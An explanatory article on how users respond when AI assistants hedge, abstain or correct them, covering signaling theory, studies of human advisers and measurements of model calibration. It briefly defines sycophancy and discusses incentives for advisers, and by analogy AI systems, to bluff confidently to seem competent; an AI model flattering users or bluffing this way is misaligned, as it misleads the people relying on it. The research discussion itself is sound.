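# How users respond to AI answers that express uncertainty or correct them

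## What counts as candor in an AI answer, and how the response is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce fluent answers. Some of these answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often sound as confident as the right ones. *Candor* here means that the assistant expresses uncertainty, says it has no answer, or tells users that something they believe is mistaken. To measure the response, researchers have shown people such answers and recorded what they did next and what they thought of the assistant.

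Researchers study both whether candor helps users and whether users like it. Candor helps if users end up with more correct answers or make better decisions. Users like it if they rate the assistant well and want to keep using it. These results can differ, since users may be irritated by an answer that leaves them better informed or content with one that misleads them.

### One question, four answers

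Suppose a user asks what year Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. A plain answer would be "1921." A hedged answer would be "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1921." An abstention would be "I don't know." A correction would point out that Einstein received the 1921 physics prize for his work on the photoelectric effect and never won one for relativity. The plain and hedged answers both give the right year but leave the false premise uncorrected, and the hedged answer expresses doubt only about the date, which is right. Candor does not guarantee accuracy, since an assistant can also express doubt about a right answer or correct a user who was not wrong.

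A *hedge* is wording that marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a study of ways to convey uncertain data, lists "perhaps," "might" and "could be" as common examples. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge in an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some of the engine's answers used a first-person hedge, which includes the word "I" ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and others used a general hedge without it ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the answer stayed the same.

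*Abstention* means giving no answer because the system lacks the knowledge or the confidence. Much of the technical literature uses the word more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, replies that refute the question, and refusals on grounds of harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, also counts "I am not sure" and remarks on faults in the question as abstention. This broad definition suits engineers who want to know whether a model avoided bluffing, but it works poorly for studying users, because a hedge leaves them an answer to adopt, an abstention leaves them none, and a correction asks them to give up something they already thought.

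A *correction* tells users that one of their claims, premises or judgments is wrong or doubtful. The judgment need not be about facts. For example, a user might ask whether their angry message to a colleague was fair, and the AI might answer that it was not. The opposite is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or validating the user when independent judgment would not support it.

Safety refusals are the closest of three things that should be distinguished from candor. Wen and colleagues group reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the question, the model's knowledge, or human values such as safety and privacy. A system that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well contain the information. It refuses because of a rule about how the information may be used, not because it doubts the facts, so a user's annoyance at the refusal is poor evidence of how people respond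 to "I don't know."

A blanket disclaimer, such as a line under every reply warning that AI can make mistakes, is candid in a general way, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt because it appears under all of them. A hedge can help if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

A numerical confidence score, like a hedge, applies to a specific answer, but it also states the degree of doubt, which a hedge leaves the reader to judge. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how much confidence a sentence conveyed on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence with both "if I recall correctly" and "might" drew ratings from 45 to 65, while an unhedged statement about where two people first met drew ratings from 70 to 85. However, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people, including experts, often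 misread numerical uncertainty and found verbal expressions more intuitive.

### Reliance, accuracy, trust and approval

*Reliance* is the behavior of adopting the AI's answer or following its advice. *Overreliance* is adopting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses this behavioral sense and gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security flaw. *Final accuracy* is the share of questions on which the user's last answer is correct.

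*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, trust as an attitude of the user, and reliance as the behavior that may follow. Questionnaires divide trust into *trust belief*, the view that the system is able and honest, and *trust intention*, the wish to go on using it. Kim and colleagues averaged ratings of six statements for trust belief and four for trust intention, each on a five-point scale. Whether users take candor as a sign of honesty is a question about trust belief, and the theory of costly signals (acts too hard for the dishonest to copy) is relevant to it. *Approval* covers users' ratings of satisfaction, liking, respect or preference. Some studies also ask users how sure they are that an answer is right, and then compare how well the users' confidence and the model's own confidence predict whether it is.

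People who stop accepting everything an AI produces can seem more careful without being more accurate, so reliance and accuracy are easy to confuse. In an invented example, an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions, six correctly and four wrongly, and a user who rejects an answer gives the opposite one.

| The AI's answers | Right answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | All answers accepted (of 10) | User's correct final answers (of 10) |
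|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Hedges, and the user drops two wrong answers | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Hedges, and the user drops one wrong and one right answer | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Hedges, and the user drops two right answers | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

In all three cases, hedging lowers the number of answers users accept from nine to seven. Accuracy starts at seven, then rises to nine in one case, stays the same in another and falls to five in the third. A researcher who counted only accepted answers would judge all three cases equally successful.

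People who follow an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only correct answers, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones. Measuring accuracy alone can also mislead. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a design change can raise accuracy merely by getting people to follow a mostly reliable AI more often, without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

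Yes-or-no questions slightly overstate the benefit of rejecting a wrong AI answer, because rejecting it leaves the user with the right one. On an open question, the user may replace it with another wrong answer. When the AI abstains, there is no answer to accept, so final accuracy depends on whether the user guesses, searches elsewhere or gives up. When the AI corrects the user, reliance means abandoning one's own claim, and overreliance means abandoning a claim that was true.

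### Who answers first

Most laboratory studies use one of two task designs. In the AI-first design, which researchers also call concurrent, the user sees the question and the AI's answer together and then gives a single answer. In the answer-first or sequential design the user commits to an answer, sees the AI's, and may then revise. The answer-first design comes from research on human advice, where it bears the name *judge-advisor system*: the user is the judge, who decides, and the AI is the advisor. (Some authors, Kim and colleagues among them, stretch the name to cover AI-first tasks as well.)

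In an AI-first study, users may agree with the AI because they relied on it or because they would have reached the same answer alone. Kim and colleagues could estimate how often people would agree without relying on the AI, because one group of their participants never saw its answers. That group, nearly all of whom searched the internet instead, matched the AI's answers 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the answers without hedges. Agreement therefore overstates reliance considerably, but comparing randomly assigned groups is still informative. If people who see hedges agree less often than people who do not, the hedges are the likely cause.

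*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from one or several AI systems, uses the answer-first design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave their prediction and confidence again. From the two answers, a researcher can compute the switch fraction, which is the share of cases in which users change their answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, a researcher can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a user moves toward the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and the user's first estimate. Someone who guesses 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of one half.

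When a user and the AI disagree, researchers can also use the user's first answer to see how the AI affected the user's judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes. If the user was right at first and the AI is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. If the user was wrong at first and the AI is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance, a form of underreliance.

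When a user's first answer already matches the AI's, their agreement reveals almost nothing about reliance. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, and its main experiment withheld advice when the answers matched. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes an older convention that counts users as overreliant if they keep a wrong first answer after the AI gives the same one. The newer scheme leaves those users out, so the same data can yield two different rates of overreliance.

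Of those 22 studies, 20 had users answer first and four used the AI-first design, with some using both. This proportion may not be representative of AI research in general, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer. In answer-first studies, users may anchor on their first guess, and many real decisions include no such step, as Schoeffer and colleagues note. According to *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce overreliance but may increase underreliance. An answer-first study may therefore make users look more independent than they are when they type a question into a chatbot. The design also requires users to have an initial view. Kim and colleagues chose the AI-first design because they did not expect participants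 to be able to answer the study's medical questions unaided.

Neither design closely resembles a long conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns, and that a user may accept one part of a reply and reject another, or accept the argument and ignore the recommendation. For open-ended work, they propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, whether the user checked any sources, and whether the user reached their goal, even if that means checking days or weeks later.

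### Comparing users with users, and answers with answers

A *between-subjects* study compares people who see hedges with people who never do. It shows how hedging affects users' opinion of the assistant as a whole. A *within-subjects* study compares the same people's responses to answers with and without hedges, so differences between individuals, such as a general readiness to believe computers, don't distort the comparison.

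Kim and colleagues compared agreement with the AI both between groups and within them, and the two comparisons gave different results. Two groups saw hedges on half of the AI's answers, and another saw none. Agreement was 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. It was significantly lower in the group that saw first-person hedges (74.8%), but not in the group that saw general hedges (77.6%). Within the groups, general hedges significantly reduced agreement, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while the drop with first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

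Users may interpret an unhedged answer differently when the same assistant hedges elsewhere. They may take it as a sign of confidence, or they may trust it less because the hedges made them doubt the whole system. In either case, the unhedged answers in a mixed set would not be a neutral baseline. This is only a suggestion, because the percentages come from separate statistical models, but it is a reason to check which comparison produced any result on hedging.

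### What users report and what they do

Research on trust in AI relies mostly on questionnaires. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that 24 measured trust by self-report alone and two by behavior alone. Twelve did not define trust. Even reliance is sometimes measured by self-report. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two kinds of decision support in industry, measures "intended reliance," or how willing people say they are to rely on a system for later tasks.

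Such self-reports can differ from what people actually did. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their final answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have given the answer that sounded more respectable. Others may have counted reading the links' titles, as one participant more or less described doing.

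How much people trust AI can differ from how much they use it, even when they remember both accurately. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. People can rely on a system they doubt because it is convenient or they face a deadline, and they can overrule a system they trust because they are confident in their own judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

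Favorable ratings can also accompany overreliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who overrelied more on the AI tended to enjoy the task slightly more (a correlation of 0.1) and to feel closer to the AI (0.22), on a scale that included questions about trust. More accurate people also felt closer to it (0.26). These correlations are weak and do not establish causation, but a favorable rating of that AI would have done little to identify the users it had misled.

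## What signaling theory and studies of human advisers predict

Long before chatbots, economists were studying when an adviser's words reveal how good the adviser is, and psychologists were testing how people treat advisers who sound sure or unsure. Their results lead to different predictions about how users will respond to candor from an AI.

### When an admission of doubt is informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who cannot observe how able a job applicant is. Education can reveal ability in his model even if it teaches nothing useful, because able people find it easier to complete. Such an act, called a *costly signal*, separates able applicants from the rest only if the benefit of being believed outweighs the burden for able applicants but not for the others. Even a heavy burden does not separate them if the burden and the benefit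 are the same for everyone, because then either all applicants will take it on or none will.

*Cheap talk* is communication that involves no expense or penalty for the speaker. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that it can still be informative if the speaker and listener want similar outcomes, but becomes less precise as their interests diverge. Backus and Little write in *I Don't Know* (2018) that later research makes clear that experts often have reason to distort their advice, pander to what decision-makers already believe, and overstate how precise their information is.

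Admitting ignorance can lower clients' approval of an adviser without helping them judge the adviser. In an invented example, Ann and Bob are advisers who each get eight answers in ten right. Ann can tell which two of her answers are wrong guesses, but Bob can't tell his right answers from his wrong ones. Either of them loses 3 points of approval by saying "I'm not sure", because clients dislike hearing it, but gains 5 points from a reputation for honesty. Both come out 2 points ahead, so both hedge, and clients can't tell which adviser they have. If the reputation added only 2 points, neither would hedge. As long as both lose the same 3 points, changing the value of the reputation can't make Ann hedge without making Bob hedge too.

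Now suppose that clients check every answer afterwards and take away 5 points for false modesty, meaning a hedge on an answer that proves right. Ann hedges only her wrong answers, so she still loses 3 points per hedge. Bob hedges at random, and four in five of his hedges fall on right answers, so he loses an average of 7 points per hedge, 4 more than Ann. The reputation they would gain by hedging is worth 5 points, so only Ann hedges.

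Clients could punish false confidence instead. Suppose they give no credit for hedging, so a confident answer earns 3 points more than a hedged one, but a confident answer that proves wrong loses 10. Sounding confident then raises the expected score whenever the chance of error is below 30%. Bob has a 20% chance of error on every answer, so confidence gains him 3 points and loses him 2 on average, and he always sounds sure. Ann sounds sure on her eight correct answers and hedges the two wrong ones. In both versions, the hedge is informative because the clients' checks make hedging a better choice for Ann than for Bob.

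### Why lost approval does not prove an AI honest

Developers can train or instruct a language model to express doubt whether or not it can tell when it is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how users respond to abstention, used prompts to produce correct answers, false answers and refusals from the same two models. The refusals followed a standard wording that the researchers had chosen. Developers can produce disagreement just as easily, since a model instructed to challenge the user can object to true claims as well as false ones. A developer with an unreliable model may therefore lose no more approval from these behaviors than a developer with a reliable one. The two developers would then be in the same position as Ann and Bob before anyone checked their answers.

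A company's willingness to give up some approval could be evidence of honesty if honest companies care less about approval than dishonest ones do, because the same loss would then hurt them less. But that willingness would show only how much the company wants to please, and a sincere developer can still build a model that hedges on the wrong answers.

People use the same assistant many times and can check its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own field for several months may notice whether its hedged answers are wrong more often than its confident ones. Advisers who expect to be checked in this way have a reason to protect their record. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experimental joint venture in which leaders knew more than their followers about the likely returns and could recommend investing. The leaders protected their credibility by holding back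 some recommendations that could have made them money.

In theory, however, experts may not be honest even when their answers are later checked. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience later learns the truth. The expert typically does not want to report honestly and can credibly convey only part of what they know.

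Backus and Little explain why the problem is especially hard for "I don't know." In their model, competent experts learn the answer to any answerable question, incompetent experts learn nothing, and all of them want to look competent. Suppose half of the experts are competent, half of the questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. A third of the experts who lack an answer are then competent but facing an unanswerable question. If an expert admits ignorance, the client should therefore put the chance that the expert is competent at one in three. A wrong guess leads to the same estimate, because it shows only that the expert didn't know. If the guess is right, a client who expects honesty will take the expert for competent. Since half of guesses are right, guessing raises the client's average estimate to two in three.

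As a remedy, Backus and Little propose checking whether the question was answerable. In their model, competent experts can recognize an unanswerable question, so they can say "I don't know" and expect the check to support them. Incompetent experts who guess risk giving a confident answer to an unanswerable question, because they can't recognize one. Full honesty also requires that the client learn the right answer or that the expert care at least slightly about the client's decision. Chatbot users could run a crude version of this check by asking about something nobody can know, such as next year's lottery numbers, though a chatbot that passes such an easy test may still guess confidently on harder questions.

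The pessimistic result holds only if clients think no worse of an expert for guessing wrongly than for admitting ignorance. Experiments with human advisers show that people often judge the wrong guess more harshly.

### Confident advisers before and after a mistake

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

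The students may have preferred the overconfident adviser because that adviser seemed more accurate, not because they liked confidence. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. The advisers were right on 18 of 24 trials, and on each of those 18 the overconfident adviser's forecast was closer to the outcome. Students who judged each trial separately would therefore have seen the overconfident adviser do better three times out of four.

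Confidence can reduce a speaker's credibility when it accompanies an obvious mistake. In one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), which The Psychologist describes, two fictional witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the uncertain witness more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded from later experiments that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

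Sah and colleagues tested both accounts with money at stake. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They made an estimate, saw a fictional adviser's, and could then revise their own. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. At both confidence levels, some advisers were right on all of the first five photographs and others were wrong on all five. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph and rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale at the end. Confident advisers scored higher than unsure ones when they had been accurate (4.00 versus 3.67) but lower when they had been inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

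Clients in this study penalized false confidence more than false modesty. In a second study, with 377 people, the accurate but unsure advisers lost no significant credibility when participants got free feedback. These results are closer to the version of the Ann and Bob example in which clients penalize confident errors. They also show that clients did little to discourage needless hedging.

The second study varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. One group got free feedback, another got none, and a third could buy feedback before each photograph for one ticket in the prize lottery. The table gives the average weight of advice, where 1 means fully adopting the adviser's estimate.

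| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

When people got free feedback on advisers' accuracy, they followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no significant difference. Without free feedback, they followed the more confident advisers. They rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible when they could not verify the accuracy (3.54) than when they could (4.41), but followed their advice about equally in both cases.

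People who could buy feedback to check their adviser were also less likely to do so if the adviser was confident. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on how often they bought it. Confidence therefore increases an adviser's influence and also makes mistakes less likely to be discovered. The study's advisers differed more in quality than real ones do, since few real advisers are right or wrong five times in a row. A mixed record would probably be harder to learn from.

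### Uncertain advice from advisers who sound sure

Most of these studies treat an adviser's confidence as a single quantity. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separates how sure the adviser sounds from how certain the advice is. For example, an adviser can say with full confidence that a team has a 57% chance of winning. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

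Many of the studies used sports games, with advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the example of an adviser who says the Chicago Cubs will win, says "I am not sure" before making that prediction, or gives the Cubs a 57 percent chance. People rated advisers who said they were not sure more negatively. They rated advice containing a numerical probability, a range of scores or the phrase "more likely" no lower than a flat prediction, and sometimes higher, but they liked advice less when it used the word "probably."

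When people had to choose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate probability, more than four in five chose the one who gave the probability, whichever was listed first. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, a 2022 post on an economics blog, quotes figures showing that 82.4% of participants chose the second adviser listed when that adviser gave the probability, and 16.2% did when that adviser made the flat prediction. INSEAD Knowledge reports that participants received probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than ones close to 50%, so some of the appeal may come from how strongly the advice favors one outcome.

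These results suggest that the wording of an AI's hedge matters a lot. People disliked "I'm not sure, but", which describes the speaker, whereas a percentage describes the event. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports an advantage for the impersonal wording, so speaking as "I" may weaken even a claim of certainty. However, sports fans know that nobody can be sure who will win, whereas a user who asks for a drug's maximum dose expects a definite answer to exist and may take a percentage as evidence that the AI doesn't know it.

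People may even be more likely to follow advice that expresses uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants made a numerical prediction and then saw an adviser's. In ten of the studies, the adviser was a statistical model. Some participants saw only its best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

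Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who admits the future is uncertain may seem more credible, and that people whose own guess falls outside the range may decide their guess is wrong. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a range can increase reliance on poor advice as well as good, whereas a designer would want a warning to reduce reliance on poor advice. The effect also did not depend on whether participants had information about the adviser's past performance, so expressing uncertainty can persuade people who don't know the adviser's track record.

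Plain statements of doubt can also help a recognized expert. Zakary Tormala and Uma Karmarkar gave people favorable reviews of a new restaurant, with the same core comments in every version (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Tormala said in an interview published by DailyGood that people would pay more for a meal there when an expert reviewer was uncertain about the rating than when the expert was certain. The reviewer's doubt concerned a matter of taste, and people already had a reason to respect the reviewer. The anonymous sports advisers had no such standing, so saying "not sure" may have counted more heavily against them.

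*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert if their confidence varied between predictions, even when it was lower on average. An AI that hedges selectively might likewise gain credibility for its unhedged answers, though Nahar and colleagues found no gain in perceived accuracy for systems that sometimes refused to answer.

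### Rival predictions for AI

The confidence heuristic predicts that users will rate an AI that says "I'm not sure" as less able and follow its hedged answers less, even when those answers are right. Corrections may also lower users' opinion of an AI. People who get no feedback may judge advisers by whether the advisers agree with them, a tendency that Jaquiery (2021) studied with perceptual judgments and estimates of dates. Users who do this would rate an assistant that corrects their mistake below one that repeats it.

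The studies of probabilities, ranges and restaurant reviews predict that users will trust a hedged answer as much as a plain one, or more, at least when the AI expresses doubt about the world or already has a reputation for expertise. This should hold even when users don't know whether the answer is right. Relying more on the AI would benefit them only if its answers were accurate enough to justify it.

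The experiments on witnesses and weight estimates predict that users will give an AI credit for admitting uncertainty only after they can see whether its answer was right. An AI that hedged a wrong answer should then keep more credibility than one that gave the same answer confidently, while hedging a right answer should add little or no credibility. To test this, a study must reveal the correct answers and then measure what users think of the AI or do with its next answer. Outside the laboratory, checking a chatbot's answers usually takes some effort, and if users behave like the people who had to pay for feedback, they will check least when the chatbot sounds most confident.

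## How confident users think the model is, and how confident it is

Users who seldom check a chatbot's answers have to judge them by how they sound. This works only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, and if users notice the difference. Researchers test this by comparing whether each answer is right, how confident the model is in it, and how confident a reader is in it.

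### How to measure a model's confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If C gets 46%, the model's confidence in C is 46%. The answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, so researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

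*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* points out that companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models. Without them, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods can mislead. A stated percentage is generated text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may be a way of speaking learned in training. Answers can also agree because the model makes the same mistake every time.

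Once every answer has a confidence score, two measures show how good the scores are. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 100%, and compute:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in the bin − share of right answers in the bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five, of which three are right, and 50% confident in the other five, of which two are right. Its confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. A perfect score is 0, and too little confidence counts as much as too much.

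The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC or AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence ÷ (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

Suppose a model has 90% and 60% confidence in two right answers, and 70% and 40% in two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 60% and 70%, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one give 1. Ties usually count as half a pair.

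A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUC. If it is 60% confident in every answer and 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0 but its AUC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Similarly, a blanket disclaimer can be accurate without helping users tell which answers are wrong.

### How far users' confidence departs from the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures ECE and AUC for models and for the people reading their answers. The *calibration gap* is how much higher the readers' ECE is than the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is how much lower the readers' AUC is.

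The researchers used three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from high-school physics to professional law. GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023 and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and all three are far behind today's leading models.

The two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they then gave their own answer.

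In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, which the model wrote without instructions about how sure to sound. The table's results for wording matched to the model's confidence come from the second experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
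| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the discrimination gap was large for all three models, between 0.14 and 0.19. The models' internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers did little better than chance. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, but it was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated how often those two models were right.

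The choice of questions probably makes people seem to overrate these models more than they do in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 85% of an initial 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A participant who rated every answer 80% likely to be right would have overestimated its accuracy by 17 points on the experiment's questions but underestimated it by 5 points on the initial set. The drop was smaller for GPT-3.5, from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's accuracy barely changed. The choice of questions is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, because AUC does not depend on the overall share of right answers.

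### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that opened with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Each answer then gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

The opening words strongly affected people's confidence in an answer. For every model, they were most confident in "sure" answers, less confident in "somewhat sure" ones, and least confident in "not sure" ones. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favored no difference.

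Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They had assigned the three openings without regard to that confidence, so they kept only the ratings of answers whose opening happened to match it. For GPT-3.5, the matching opening was "I am not sure" at a confidence of 65% or less, "I am somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "I am sure" above 75%. Among the ratings they kept, readers' AUC rose for all three models and their ECE fell. For GPT-4o mini, readers' confidence was better calibrated than the model's own.

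This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69 and their ECE was 0.20 instead of 0.15, both still better than with default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, had similar results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one stock phrase.

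But matched wording did not help participants answer more multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which showing people confidence scores brought their trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right.

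Users at home can look up a doubtful answer, so a good hedge may help them more than it helped these participants. But Steyvers and colleagues chose the wording of the hedges and had access to the models' probabilities, while chatbot users depend on the hedges a model produces without such help.

### What an ordinary hedge is worth

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to in *Wrong with Confidence*. In May 2026 they asked 142 factual questions of five models whose weights anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. Each question came in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might."

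The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a hedge, which is about 2.2. In other words, a hedge was 2.2 times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. An ideal reader would use this ratio to update the odds of an error:

odds of an error after reading the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

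About 44% of the answers were wrong, so before reading an answer, the odds that it was wrong were 0.44 to 0.56, or about 0.8. A hedge multiplies those odds by 2.2, raising them to nearly 1.8, which is a 64% chance of error. The likelihood ratio for an answer without a hedge is 0.85, because 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 88.9% of right ones. That lowers the odds to about 0.68, a 40% chance of error. These results agree with the error rates that Sadi and colleagues counted directly, 64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones.

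A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but its absence was little reassurance. Of all the answers, 44% were wrong, and the rate among unhedged answers was only four points lower. Most of the errors were in unhedged answers.

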